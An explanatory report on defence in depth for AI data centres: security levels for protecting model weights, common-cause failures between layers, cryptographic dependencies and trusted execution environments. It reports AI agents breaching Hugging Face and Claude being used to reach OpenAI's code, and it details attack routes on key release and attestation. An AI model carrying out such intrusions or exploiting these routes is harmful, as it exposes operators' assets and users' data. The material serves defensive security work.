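# Graceful degradation of layered defences for AI infrastructure

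## What are the layers, and what does it mean for them to degrade gracefully?

In engineering, a system degrades gracefully when it loses performance in proportion to the damage it suffers, instead of failing all at once. Security engineers usually put several defences around a valuable asset so that the failure of one does not expose it. They call this defence in depth. The protection that remains after an attacker has broken some of the defences is the asset's residual protection, and layered defences degrade gracefully if it shrinks step by step.

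AI infrastructure here means the AI data centre, a building or campus full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. The most valuable things it holds are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model, though they would also need its architecture, which they might infer from the weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many of the developer's restrictions are built into the weights, so they offer little protection once the weights are stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that someone who holds the weights could strip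 the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

### One request and one set of weights

A burglar approaching the site meets a fence, then guards and locked doors, but a customer's question to a chatbot arrives by cable and meets a firewall instead. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July 2026 draft guideline (SP 800-239) from the US standards institute NIST, gives a general map of what comes after the firewall, with four zones. The question enters through the access zone, where a gateway checks credentials, logs and filters the request, and sends it to a suitable server in the computing zone. The server consists of a host (a computer with an operating system and administrators) and usually several AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. Each accelerator has very fast memory in the same package, which holds the weights while the model is running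 because the chip has to read them repeatedly to produce an answer. The answer then leaves by the same route.

The weights take a different route. They are created in the computing zone during training, and the training software frequently saves copies, called checkpoints, to the data storage zone. To put the model into service, a server fetches a copy over the internal network and the host passes it to the accelerators. A model too large for one chip is split across several, joined by fast links. In ordinary service, the weights don't need to leave the building. A question and its answer may come to a few kilobytes, whereas RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes. Much of the inner defence depends on that difference, because a zone that sends out only small amounts of data can have a low limit on outgoing traffic.

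The management zone does not fit the picture of defences as rings around a centre. Administrators configure everything else from there, partly through the baseboard management controller, a separate processor on each server's motherboard that works independently of the host's operating system and can change firmware and boot settings. An attacker who takes over this zone does not have to break through the gateway, the network and the host in turn, because all three are configured from it. RAND makes the same point more generally, listing 38 ways to try to get at model weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. Many of these are separate routes to the weights, so spending on closing one does not make up for a gap in another.

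Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment. They leave the fence, the building, the power and cooling machinery, the supply chain and the staff to a companion effort, and NIST's framework for the whole site is still in progress.

### How strong the layers have to be

The defence a system needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND therefore grades systems by the strongest attacker they could probably stop, on a scale from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5.

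| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Example of what the level adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on local devices | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying | 2 |
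| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading cyber powers | Hardware limits on the rate of output | 4 |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use | 8 |

The doubling in the last column reflects expert judgement more than calculation. From SL3 upwards, the designer has to assume that the attacker has some access or ability nobody planned for. At SL4 this includes a large stock of zero-days (software flaws the vendor does not yet know about), so relying on a single strong layer is risky. RAND's interviewees agreed fairly well about the lower levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Layers with a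 common administrator or supplier are also not independent, so eight of them should count as fewer than eight.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) tries to specify what the top level, SL5, would require. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to. The standard is an early draft. Version 0.1 came out in March 2026, and the web edition was still version 0.1 in June. It is designed to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also draw on state infrastructure and access that took decades to develop.

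The architecture consists of nested layers. The outermost, inside any site fences, is the Red Zone, a radio-shielded and normally windowless enclosure that follows US standards for rooms holding secret intelligence. People enter through interlocking doors, and two cleared staff must be present at all times. The SL5 Network runs inside the Red Zone and is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. Researchers and AI systems run experiments there. Deeper still are the weight enclaves, isolated network zones that contain only the weights and the systems that need direct access to them. Nobody can write code interactively inside an enclave, and every program must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs. Hardware limits how much data can leave. The accelerator, at the centre, must keep its data secure even from its own host. It receives encrypted data and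 decrypts them internally, and even an administrator with full control of the host should be unable to read the protected memory.

Two of these layers are meant to work even if others fail. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even if the host is compromised, and the outbound cap to limit the loss even if nobody detects the attempt. Their design requires graceful degradation, but for now this is partly an aspiration. They acknowledge that the memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the host's processor, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

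A model on an air-gapped network cannot serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model earns more from internal work than from serving customers. RAND faced the same limit, so it exempts weights in production use from complete isolation and asks for more research on how to serve a model at SL5. A company that sells access to its best model over the internet therefore keeps at least one copy behind thinner defences than the SL5 design provides.

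The NIST draft is more useful for exposed sites, where tenants share chips and data flow in from outside. Guo and Tomlinson pay more attention to damage other than theft, though they do not grade defences by attacker. In the centres they describe, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a weeks-long training run.

### Three kinds of loss

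Security engineers divide protection into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the asset), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (its owner can use it). An operator can lose one and keep the others, and graceful degradation means something different for each.

For availability, graceful degradation has its usual engineering meaning. If a tenth of the accelerators fail, a system that degrades gracefully still handles about nine tenths of the load, or serves everybody a little more slowly. Guo and Tomlinson list ways to achieve this, such as spare hardware, checkpoints, and "dynamic replay", in which the surviving machines recompute only the part of a training step that a failed one lost. An attacker can also take a service down by flooding it with queries that take a lot of compute or by attacking the cooling system. The outage may be expensive, but the service comes back once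 the operator has repaired the cause.

Damage to integrity is also reversible if somebody notices it. Defective chips can return wrong results without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attacks on GPU memory altered models and made them much less accurate. An operator who compares the running weights with a trusted copy every day loses about a day's work if they are altered. If nobody compares them, the altered version gets into the backups, and eventually there may be no clean copy to restore. Integrity therefore degrades gracefully when the damage is limited in time, which requires a reference that the attacker could not reach. RAND asks for a modest version of this from SL3 on, with frequent checks of systems against a known-good configuration.

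Once someone else has a complete copy of the weights, confidentiality cannot be restored. The operator can rebuild its defences and replace every key, but this will only protect the next model. Layered defences can still influence how the attacker gets to that point. They can limit what leaks, for example to a fragment of the file or an encrypted copy without its key. They can also delay the leak and warn the operator while there is still time to cut it off. Delay and warning have to come together, because an extra month is of little use if nobody reads the logs, and an alarm that goes off after the whole file has left is too late to stop the theft.

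Limiting outbound bandwidth helps protect terabytes of data but does little for short secrets, which can leak all at once. An engineer can carry a model's architecture out in their head, as RAND notes, and a 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long. If an attacker already has an encrypted copy of the weights, stealing that key immediately gives them the whole model.

The three aims also conflict. A network encryptor that cuts the connection when it fails protects secrecy but interrupts work, and Thiergart and colleagues list redundancy for such devices among their open questions. RAND firmly favours secrecy at SL5, where it would bar engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical fault in production.

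### What remains after each failure

The table covers failures in the SL5 architecture one at a time, under the optimistic assumption that every surviving layer performs as Thiergart and colleagues specify.

| Layers that have failed | What the attacker has | What still protects the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fence and outer building | Corridors, perhaps power and cooling; service may stop | Red Zone walls and alarms, and every network and chip defence |
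| Air gap | The wider SL5 Network: research code, experiments, model outputs | Enclave boundary, signed-code rule, accelerator, outbound cap |
| Air gap, enclave boundary and host | The machines that feed the accelerators; the power to halt or disrupt jobs | Accelerator's own memory protection and encryption, outbound cap |
| All of these and the accelerator | Readable weights, still inside the enclave | Outbound cap, and the time it gives the operator to respond |
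| All of these and the outbound cap | A complete copy outside | Nothing; clean copies can still restore service and integrity |
| Fence, building and Red Zone walls | The racks themselves | Tamper detection, erasure of keys, encryption |

The defences degrade fairly gracefully over the first four rows. The attacker gains something at each step, and some of the losses are serious, such as the AI company's valuable research code, but the attacker does not get the weights. Nearly all the loss of secrecy occurs between the fourth and fifth rows. This makes the outbound cap unusually important, and it is also the layer that RAND's experts argued about most heatedly. Some thought such limits were highly effective and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

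The last row is different because an intruder standing at the racks can carry hardware out the door, so a limit on network traffic no longer matters. Any remaining protection depends on how well the equipment resists tampering, an attack that the commercial threat models exclude. A real attack also doesn't have to follow the order of the rows. An insider begins in the second or third row, and someone who plants a flaw in a chip at the factory may begin in the fourth.

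### The record so far

The public record contains leaks of model weights but no confirmed theft. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time got out irreversibly. It cites press reports of leaks of a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey published that February, identified no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. It mentioned other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

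No public case had overturned that finding by mid-October 2026, although the year's incidents were much more serious. In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, a malicious dataset ran code on one processing machine, and from there the attackers collected credentials and moved into other internal clusters within a weekend. OpenAI concluded in its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that a swarm of its own agents had likely carried out the attack. Hugging Face lost internal datasets and credentials but found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Confidentiality therefore failed in part and integrity seems to have held, though finding no evidence of tampering is weaker evidence than a check of every model against a trusted copy.

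Security testers have breached other outer layers. *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in September researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's model Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during a security test. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #192*, describes testers who got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in third-party software. He thinks there has been no major damage so far because such testers carried out most of the important hacks, and he doesn't expect this to last.

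Distillation copies a model's abilities without touching its weights, and it appears to happen on an industrial scale. The copier sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that at least seven Chinese laboratories did this to Claude. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, in a campaign that used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic's own figures are roughly right, a weight enclave would have made no difference, because the questions and answers passed through the gateway as ordinary traffic.

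The absence of a confirmed theft is also weaker evidence than it sounds. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security people it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A competent theft of weights in 2025 might well not be publicly known yet.

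## Why do separate layers fail together?

Most of the benefit of RAND's eight layers at SL5 depends on the layers failing independently. An independent layer makes theft much less likely, but one that fails for the same reasons as the others may add almost nothing. Engineers call the failure of several parts from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose an attacker has to get through three layers to reach readable weights: the network boundary, the host and the accelerator. The chance that all three fail is a chain of conditional probabilities:

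P(all fail) = P(network fails) × P(host fails, given that the network has) × P(accelerator fails, given that both have)

This formula is always true, but designers seldom know the conditional terms. They usually have a separate failure rate for each layer, from a test or an estimate of that layer alone. Multiplying these rates gives the right answer only if the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that another fails.

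If three layers each fail against 10% of serious attacks, and their failures are independent, all three fail against 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of those attacks, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that one administrator account controls all three layers and that attackers get hold of it in 2% of attacks. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, so a test of any one layer would show nothing unusual, but the stolen account causes two of those ten percentage points. When the account stays safe, each layer fails independently about 8.16% of the time, because 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816 = 0.10. The chance that all three fail is therefore 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³, or about 2.05%, which is some twenty times the 0.1% chance for fully independent layers.

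The difference comes from the later layers. The network boundary still fails in 10% of attacks. Once it has failed, there is a fair chance that the stolen account was the reason, so the host's chance of failing rises from 10% to about 27%. If both have failed, the account is the most likely explanation, and the accelerator fails in about 77% of cases. A supplier who puts the accelerator's failure rate at 10% is correct, but only as an average over all attacks. Residual protection depends on the 77% figure, because the accelerator's defences matter most when the network and host have already failed.

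### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a shorthand for this, the beta-factor model. It takes the probability Q that a component fails and splits it in two. A share β comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and the rest comes from faults of the component's own. For n components, the chance that all fail is approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

In the example, Q is 0.1 and β is 0.2, because the stolen account causes a fifth of each layer's failures. The table keeps Q at 0.1 and varies β.

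| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all three layers fail | Chance that all eight layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.000001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2.05% | 2% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5% |

Adding layers can't reduce the probability that they all fail together below βQ, where Q is the probability that a single layer fails and β is the fraction of those failures that have a common cause. If each layer fails one time in ten and only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, eight layers fail together 100,000 times more often than they would if their failures were independent.

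Strengthening individual layers doesn't help much either. In the three-layer example, halving the chance that each layer fails on its own lowers the chance of total failure from 2.05% to 2.01%. Halving the chance of losing the administrator account lowers it to about 1.05%. An organisation that spends its whole security budget on individual layers can therefore leave nearly all of the remaining risk in place.

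The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables everything, whereas a firmware flaw might affect the hosts and network switches but not the accelerators. Engineers can estimate β for pumps or valves from records of past failures, but nobody has a comparable record of attacks on weight enclaves. The figures here show how sensitive the result is to dependence between layers, but they are not estimates for any real data centre.

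### Dependence without a shared part

Layers can also fail together when they share no components, because some attackers are much better than others. Suppose 90% of attackers are ordinary and get past any given layer 2% of the time, while the other 10% are highly capable and get past it 82% of the time. The average is again 10%. Even if the layers fail independently for any particular attacker, all three fail in about 5.5% of attacks, and nearly all of those attacks come from the capable group.

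For two such layers, the chance of joint failure equals the average failure rate squared, plus the variance, which measures how much the rate differs between attackers. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* discusses similar reliability models in which the operating conditions vary instead of the attacker. The formula also supports RAND's decision to grade defences against a stated type of attacker. A failure rate averaged over teenagers and intelligence agencies is too high for the teenagers and too low for the agencies, so multiplying it across layers understates the danger from the agencies.

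Software has a similar problem, with difficult inputs in place of capable attackers. In N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces to 1978, separate teams write programs from the same specification. The system runs the programs side by side and uses the majority answer. With three versions, a mistake in one does no harm as long as the other two get that input right. The method therefore relies on the teams making mistakes on different inputs.

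In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program, and each version went through a million tests. If each version failed independently on one random input in 10,000, two versions would fail on the same input only three or four times in the million tests. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later reported that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that far more inputs than expected caused more than one of them to fail. Knight and Leveson rejected the model based on independence at the 99% confidence level, in a passage of the original study quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle.

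They limited this conclusion to the problem they had set, and supporters of the method heavily criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of the critics had misdescribed what they did. Their finding shows that designers cannot assume versions will fail independently, but it does not show that extra versions are useless. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, several versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one.

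The people who build a data centre's layers also work from common documents and assumptions. If the design of a weight enclave leaves out a maintenance connection, the network team won't filter it and the monitoring team won't watch it, even if the teams work separately. Handing the work to language models doesn't help much either. Shape of Code reports that they have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again, but versions from one model probably share more mistakes than versions from 27 programmers, because the same training produced them all.

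An operator cannot test whether its layers are independent when the failure rates in question are very low. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence where the required reliability is extremely high. They were writing at NASA about software on which lives depend, but the same difficulty applies to layered defences for AI infrastructure. Eight independent layers, each with a 10% failure rate, would all fail together once in 100 million attacks. Nobody can stage enough realistic attacks to check a number like that, so anyone who quotes one has assumed independence somewhere.

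### When the attacker chooses the weak point

A second, identical power supply protects well against wear because the two are unlikely to wear out in the same hour, but a second, identical firewall does little against someone who knows a flaw in that model, since the same flaw lets an attacker through both. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) start from this contrast in *Redundancy and diversity in security*. They note that many people in security consider redundancy without diversity useless against systematic attack and are also doubtful about diversity.

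Littlewood and Strigini disagree with the more sweeping versions of this view. They defend the use of probability in security and show that some basic results from reliability research, including results on the independence of layers of defence, also apply to security. Even when an attack is deliberate, the defender doesn't know which flaws the attacker has found or which employee the attacker has approached, and probabilities are a reasonable way to express that uncertainty.

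However, the numbers change when attackers can choose their targets. The example above treated the loss of the administrator account as a chance event that happens in 2% of attacks. An attacker who learns that one account controls three layers will concentrate on that account. If the extra effort raises the chance of stealing it from 2% to 20%, all three layers fail in about 20% of attacks, even though the layers themselves are no weaker. Records of accidental failures would not show this increase, so a β taken from equipment breakdowns is likely to be too low for security.

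### What the layers of an AI data centre have in common

The obvious candidates are these six.

| Shared dependency | Defences that rely on it | What one failure can do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Gateway, internal network, hosts, enclave rules | One bribed or deceived person weakens several layers using valid permissions |
| Identity system | Every control that checks who is asking | A forged login works at every boundary that accepts it |
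| Firmware suppliers | Network devices, management controllers, hosts, accelerators | One malicious update reaches equipment on both sides of a boundary |
| Monitoring | Detection and response at every layer | The operator loses sight of all the layers at once |
| Power | Electronic locks, cameras, network devices, servers | Many controls stop together, some of them perhaps in an unlocked state |
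| Cryptography | Logins, signed code, attestation, encrypted links and storage | Forged signatures or readable data in several layers |

Attestation, in the last row, is a signed proof, rooted in hardware, of which device is running which code.

The SL5 draft partly separates these. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on protected models, and want paired network encryptors from different suppliers. They ask for a diverse supply base only "where feasible", a significant qualification because few companies make advanced AI chips. Even the accelerator and its host, nominally separate layers, are linked where the accelerator's isolation depends on the host's processor.

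Two-person rules can also fail because both people pass through the same vetting. In the SL5 design, staff receive one of five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks at the higher levels, and only people at the top level may enter the Red Zone unescorted. If those checks consistently miss a certain kind of recruit, they can miss both members of a pair. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a private company can vet people well enough for SL5 without the government's help. They also warn of correlated attacks through software and training data, which a company might otherwise treat as unrelated risks.

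A problem at a common supplier can affect several companies at once. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), an article for the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, lists incidents from the weeks before 30 November, including a breach at Fireworks, which runs AI models for other firms, that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. The list also includes a halt to US flights caused by a router upgrade rather than an attack. Operators often install the same update across a whole site, so one update can take down a layer and its backup together.

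### One stolen key

The theft of a Microsoft signing key in 2023 is probably the clearest public case of a single stolen secret getting attackers past many boundaries. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the login system issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. Other servers let the user in if the signature is valid. According to a 2024 review by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, hackers linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Business and government email systems should have rejected tokens signed with that key, but accepted them because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks. The hackers could therefore forge valid logins to other people's mailboxes. They got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

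The victims' own passwords, login rules and administrators made no difference. A forged token takes effect after the password and second-factor checks that would have stopped the intruder. The boundary between consumer and business accounts and the boundary between one customer and the next both depended on the same signature check, although they looked separate.

The key should also have been retired by then. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the procedure contributed to a large outage, and it had no automatic process to replace them. Stopping manual replacement was meant to protect availability, but it left in service a key that hackers later used to breach customers' confidentiality. The Board reported that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

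The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through a rule its own staff had written to flag unusual mailbox access. The rule worked because it was based on what the intruder did with the mail, regardless of whether the token was valid. Separate monitoring of this kind is useful for a weight enclave too, because an alarm that relies on the same login system as the access controls will treat an intruder with forged administrator credentials as a real administrator.

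### Cryptography as a shared dependency

A stolen key can be replaced once its owner knows about the theft, but a flaw in the mathematics behind the keys would make every key of that type fail at once. Nanos and colleagues describe what depends on RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature: websites use it to prove their identity, software makers use it to sign updates, and services such as Google's login use it to sign tokens. In a data centre, an attacker who could forge these signatures might log in as an administrator, get a malicious program accepted as approved code and present a false attestation. A physical limit on outgoing data would be one of the few defences left, because it doesn't check signatures.

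Their article has "Cracking Encryption" in its subtitle but reports only rumours about 2048-bit RSA and about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two machines agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Later the same day, Anthropic published four papers, which independent cryptographers assessed in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

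The result is real but does not break either standard. Both rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and both use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Its advantage is asymptotic, meaning that it appears as n, one measure of the problem's size, becomes very large. The standards keep n fixed at 256 and add more components to reach higher security. At the sizes people use, the algorithm needs far more computation than the best known attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group writes that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest versions. (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives this figure as a number of quantum bits, but the group counts operations.) Anthropic said it had found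 no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and NPR reports that the findings do not affect RSA.

The rumour was therefore wrong about the present, but the episode still matters for how layers are designed. The review group expects the attack to improve soon and says it is unclear whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. Anthropic says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. An operator that moved its logins, signed code and encrypted links to ML-KEM and ML-DSA would make all of them depend on that one family of problems. The review group still recommends moving to the new standards, since far smaller quantum computers could break the older systems. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes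 based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both.

RSA has a more immediate but limited problem. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that researchers in San Diego and Nancy claim to have cut the number of operations needed to attack 2048-bit keys in a basic variant of RSA from 2¹¹² to 2⁹⁰. That is about four million times fewer, but still an enormous number. The attacker must also get the device that holds the key to answer billions of queries, which a well-monitored service should notice. Ordinary website certificates do not use this variant, but smart cards, code-signing systems, hardware security modules (dedicated devices for storing keys) and trusted platform modules (security chips in computers) often do. In a data centre, these may protect staff logins, software approval and master keys, so one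 weakness would affect three layers.

Hardware makes such a weakness hard to fix. A chip's root of trust, the built-in component that checks the first code to run, may be unable to accept a new signature algorithm. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that these algorithms may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* (2026) reports that the agency advised owners of national security systems to list every place where they depend on cryptography and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary. An AI company that fills a campus with one type of accelerator may be unable to change the signature algorithm without buying new chips.

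### Are dependent layers still worth having?

Layers are usually worth having even when they can fail together. An attacker who has to get through every layer can never do better than against the strongest layer alone, however closely the layers depend on each other. In the first example, three layers with a common administrator fail together in 2.05% of attacks. That is much worse than the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their separate failure rates, but a single layer would fail in 10%. Attackers who don't obtain the administrator's account still have to defeat each layer separately, which takes time and gives the operator more chances to notice them. That may be enough against criminals of moderate skill. The argument is weaker against a state that can spend years trying to obtain the administrator's account.

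Diversity also has drawbacks. With two suppliers, staff have to install two sets of updates and understand two products, and they make more configuration mistakes when they understand a product less well. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, acknowledge that the benefits of diversity for reliability, safety and security remain controversial. They recommend treating it as a way to reduce risk when nobody knows how dependable each product will be. On that view, a second supplier is worth paying for even if average quality stays the same, because it makes the operator less exposed to one very bad product.

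The ability to change cryptography quickly, which the review group also recommends, has a similar drawback. Software that accepts several algorithms contains more code, and an attacker may be able to trick it into using the weakest. Nanos and colleagues also expect that in an emergency migration AI models would write changes faster than anyone could review them, and that more outages would result.

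The benefit of diversity also depends on where the designer uses it. Suppose half the servers run one operating system and half run another, each system has a 10% chance of containing a flaw the attacker can use, and the flaws are independent. If every server holds a complete copy of the weights, an attacker can steal them through a flaw in either system, so the risk of theft rises from 10% with a single operating system to 19% with two. The risk that an attacker shuts down the whole service falls from 10% to 1%, because a full shutdown requires flaws in both systems.

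When two different encryptors protect the same cable, an eavesdropper has to defeat both, but the connection is lost if either one breaks down.

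## Can protected hardware keep model weights secret when its host computer is compromised?

An attacker who gets past the network boundary and gains administrator access to an ordinary server running a model can read the model's weights, because the server holds them in readable form in its main memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. The hardware isolates an area of the processor from the rest of the machine, so that even the operating system cannot read the code and data inside.

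Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can probably keep the weights secret from an attacker who controls only the host's software, as long as the code inside the TEE has no exploitable flaw and the processor's isolation holds. The attacker can still stop the model from running, because the host controls storage, network and power.

Encryption alone can't keep the weights secret, because a chip normally has to decrypt them before computing with them. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by allowing computation on encrypted numbers, but it is not yet practical for AI models of this size, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI company Anthropic.

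### From encrypted file to encrypted answer

Confidential inference means running a model without revealing its weights or the user's data to whoever operates the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

The AI company encrypts the weights in advance, and the host copies the encrypted file to the server. The host then starts the trusted execution environment (TEE). In NVIDIA's systems, this includes a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host's software never holds. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures its code by computing a short fingerprint that changes if any of the code changes.

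The hardware then signs the fingerprint, together with a public key that the TEE has just generated. This signed statement is the attestation. The accelerator also produces one, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how NVIDIA's H100 does it. Each chip has a unique secret burned in at the factory, which it combines with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key. It then signs a report containing 64 measurements with that key. A program inside the virtual machine checks the certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, uses an NVIDIA server to check that they are all still valid, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

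A key service elsewhere checks the attestation. If the fingerprint belongs to approved code, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it back through the host, which can't decrypt it. The TEE decrypts the weights, then re-encrypts them before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them into a protected region of its memory. If the operator also wants to protect users' data, questions arrive and answers leave encrypted.

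| Step | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can alter | What the attacker can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights arrive | The encrypted file, and can keep a copy | The file, though authenticated encryption exposes the change | Delivery |
| The hardware measures the code | The code itself, which is normally not secret | The code, which changes the fingerprint | Start-up |
| The hardware signs the fingerprint | The signed report | Nothing, unless the signature scheme or its key fails | Delivery of the report |
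| The key service releases the key | A reply that only the TEE can open | The release rules, but only with access to the key service | The request or the reply |
| The TEE decrypts and runs the model | Size and timing of transfers, and some command labels | The order of some commands, on the H100 | The job, at any moment |
| Results leave | Length and timing of encrypted answers | Nothing without detection | Delivery |

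An attacker who controls the host can interrupt the work at any step. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, which outlines such a system, does not guarantee availability, because whoever operates the machines can refuse to start a job or can end it. The attacker can therefore control whether the service runs, but cannot read the weights if the trusted execution environment (TEE) works.

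The encrypted copy also has some value to an attacker, who can store it for years and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption.

### Getting the key without breaking the TEE

An attacker may find it easier to get the key service to release the key than to break into the trusted execution environment (TEE). Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the key service.

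The most convenient place to keep the key that decrypts the weights is the cloud provider's own key service. However, an attacker who steals the AI company's cloud administrator account could find the encrypted weights, change the rules for releasing the key, and decrypt the weights. If the same account also administers the hosts, stealing it defeats both the host and the trusted execution environment (TEE), without exploiting any flaw in the hardware. The company can instead run a key service on its own machine, so that the cloud account doesn't control the key. But it then has to write the attestation checks itself, and a mistake in them could send the key to a fake TEE.

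The company can also run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively call for this. (RAND's advice and the design paper are not independent endorsements, because the chief executive of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, co-wrote the RAND report.) Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key may exist only in the machine's memory. Losing power could then destroy the only key to the encrypted weights, unless the company has stored a copy elsewhere, whole or in parts.

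The company also needs to update the release rules when engineers fix a flaw in the TEE's code, because the hardware will still sign the old version's fingerprint. Unless the company removes that fingerprint from the approved list, an attacker who administers the host can start the old version, exploit the flaw and collect the key. The rules also need to reject TEEs in debug mode, which engineers use to inspect a running TEE, because an attacker could use it to read the key. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights.

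OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, proposed a common format for release rules in September 2026. Its Weight Custody Manifest is for AI developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own servers and therefore administer the host. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an exchange in which the TEE requests a single-use challenge, and the attestation ties that challenge to the measured code and to a key for the reply. This prevents an attacker from reusing an old attestation. The developer can withdraw permission later, but can't recover weights that somebody has already extracted.

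The proposal has little public evidence behind it so far. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration runs the key service and the model's side in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite's 91 checks use synthetic certificates and skip the GPU's cryptographic verification. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works as written, but not that a particular server protects the weights. Pogorelec also notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. Physical attacks can make such extraction possible.

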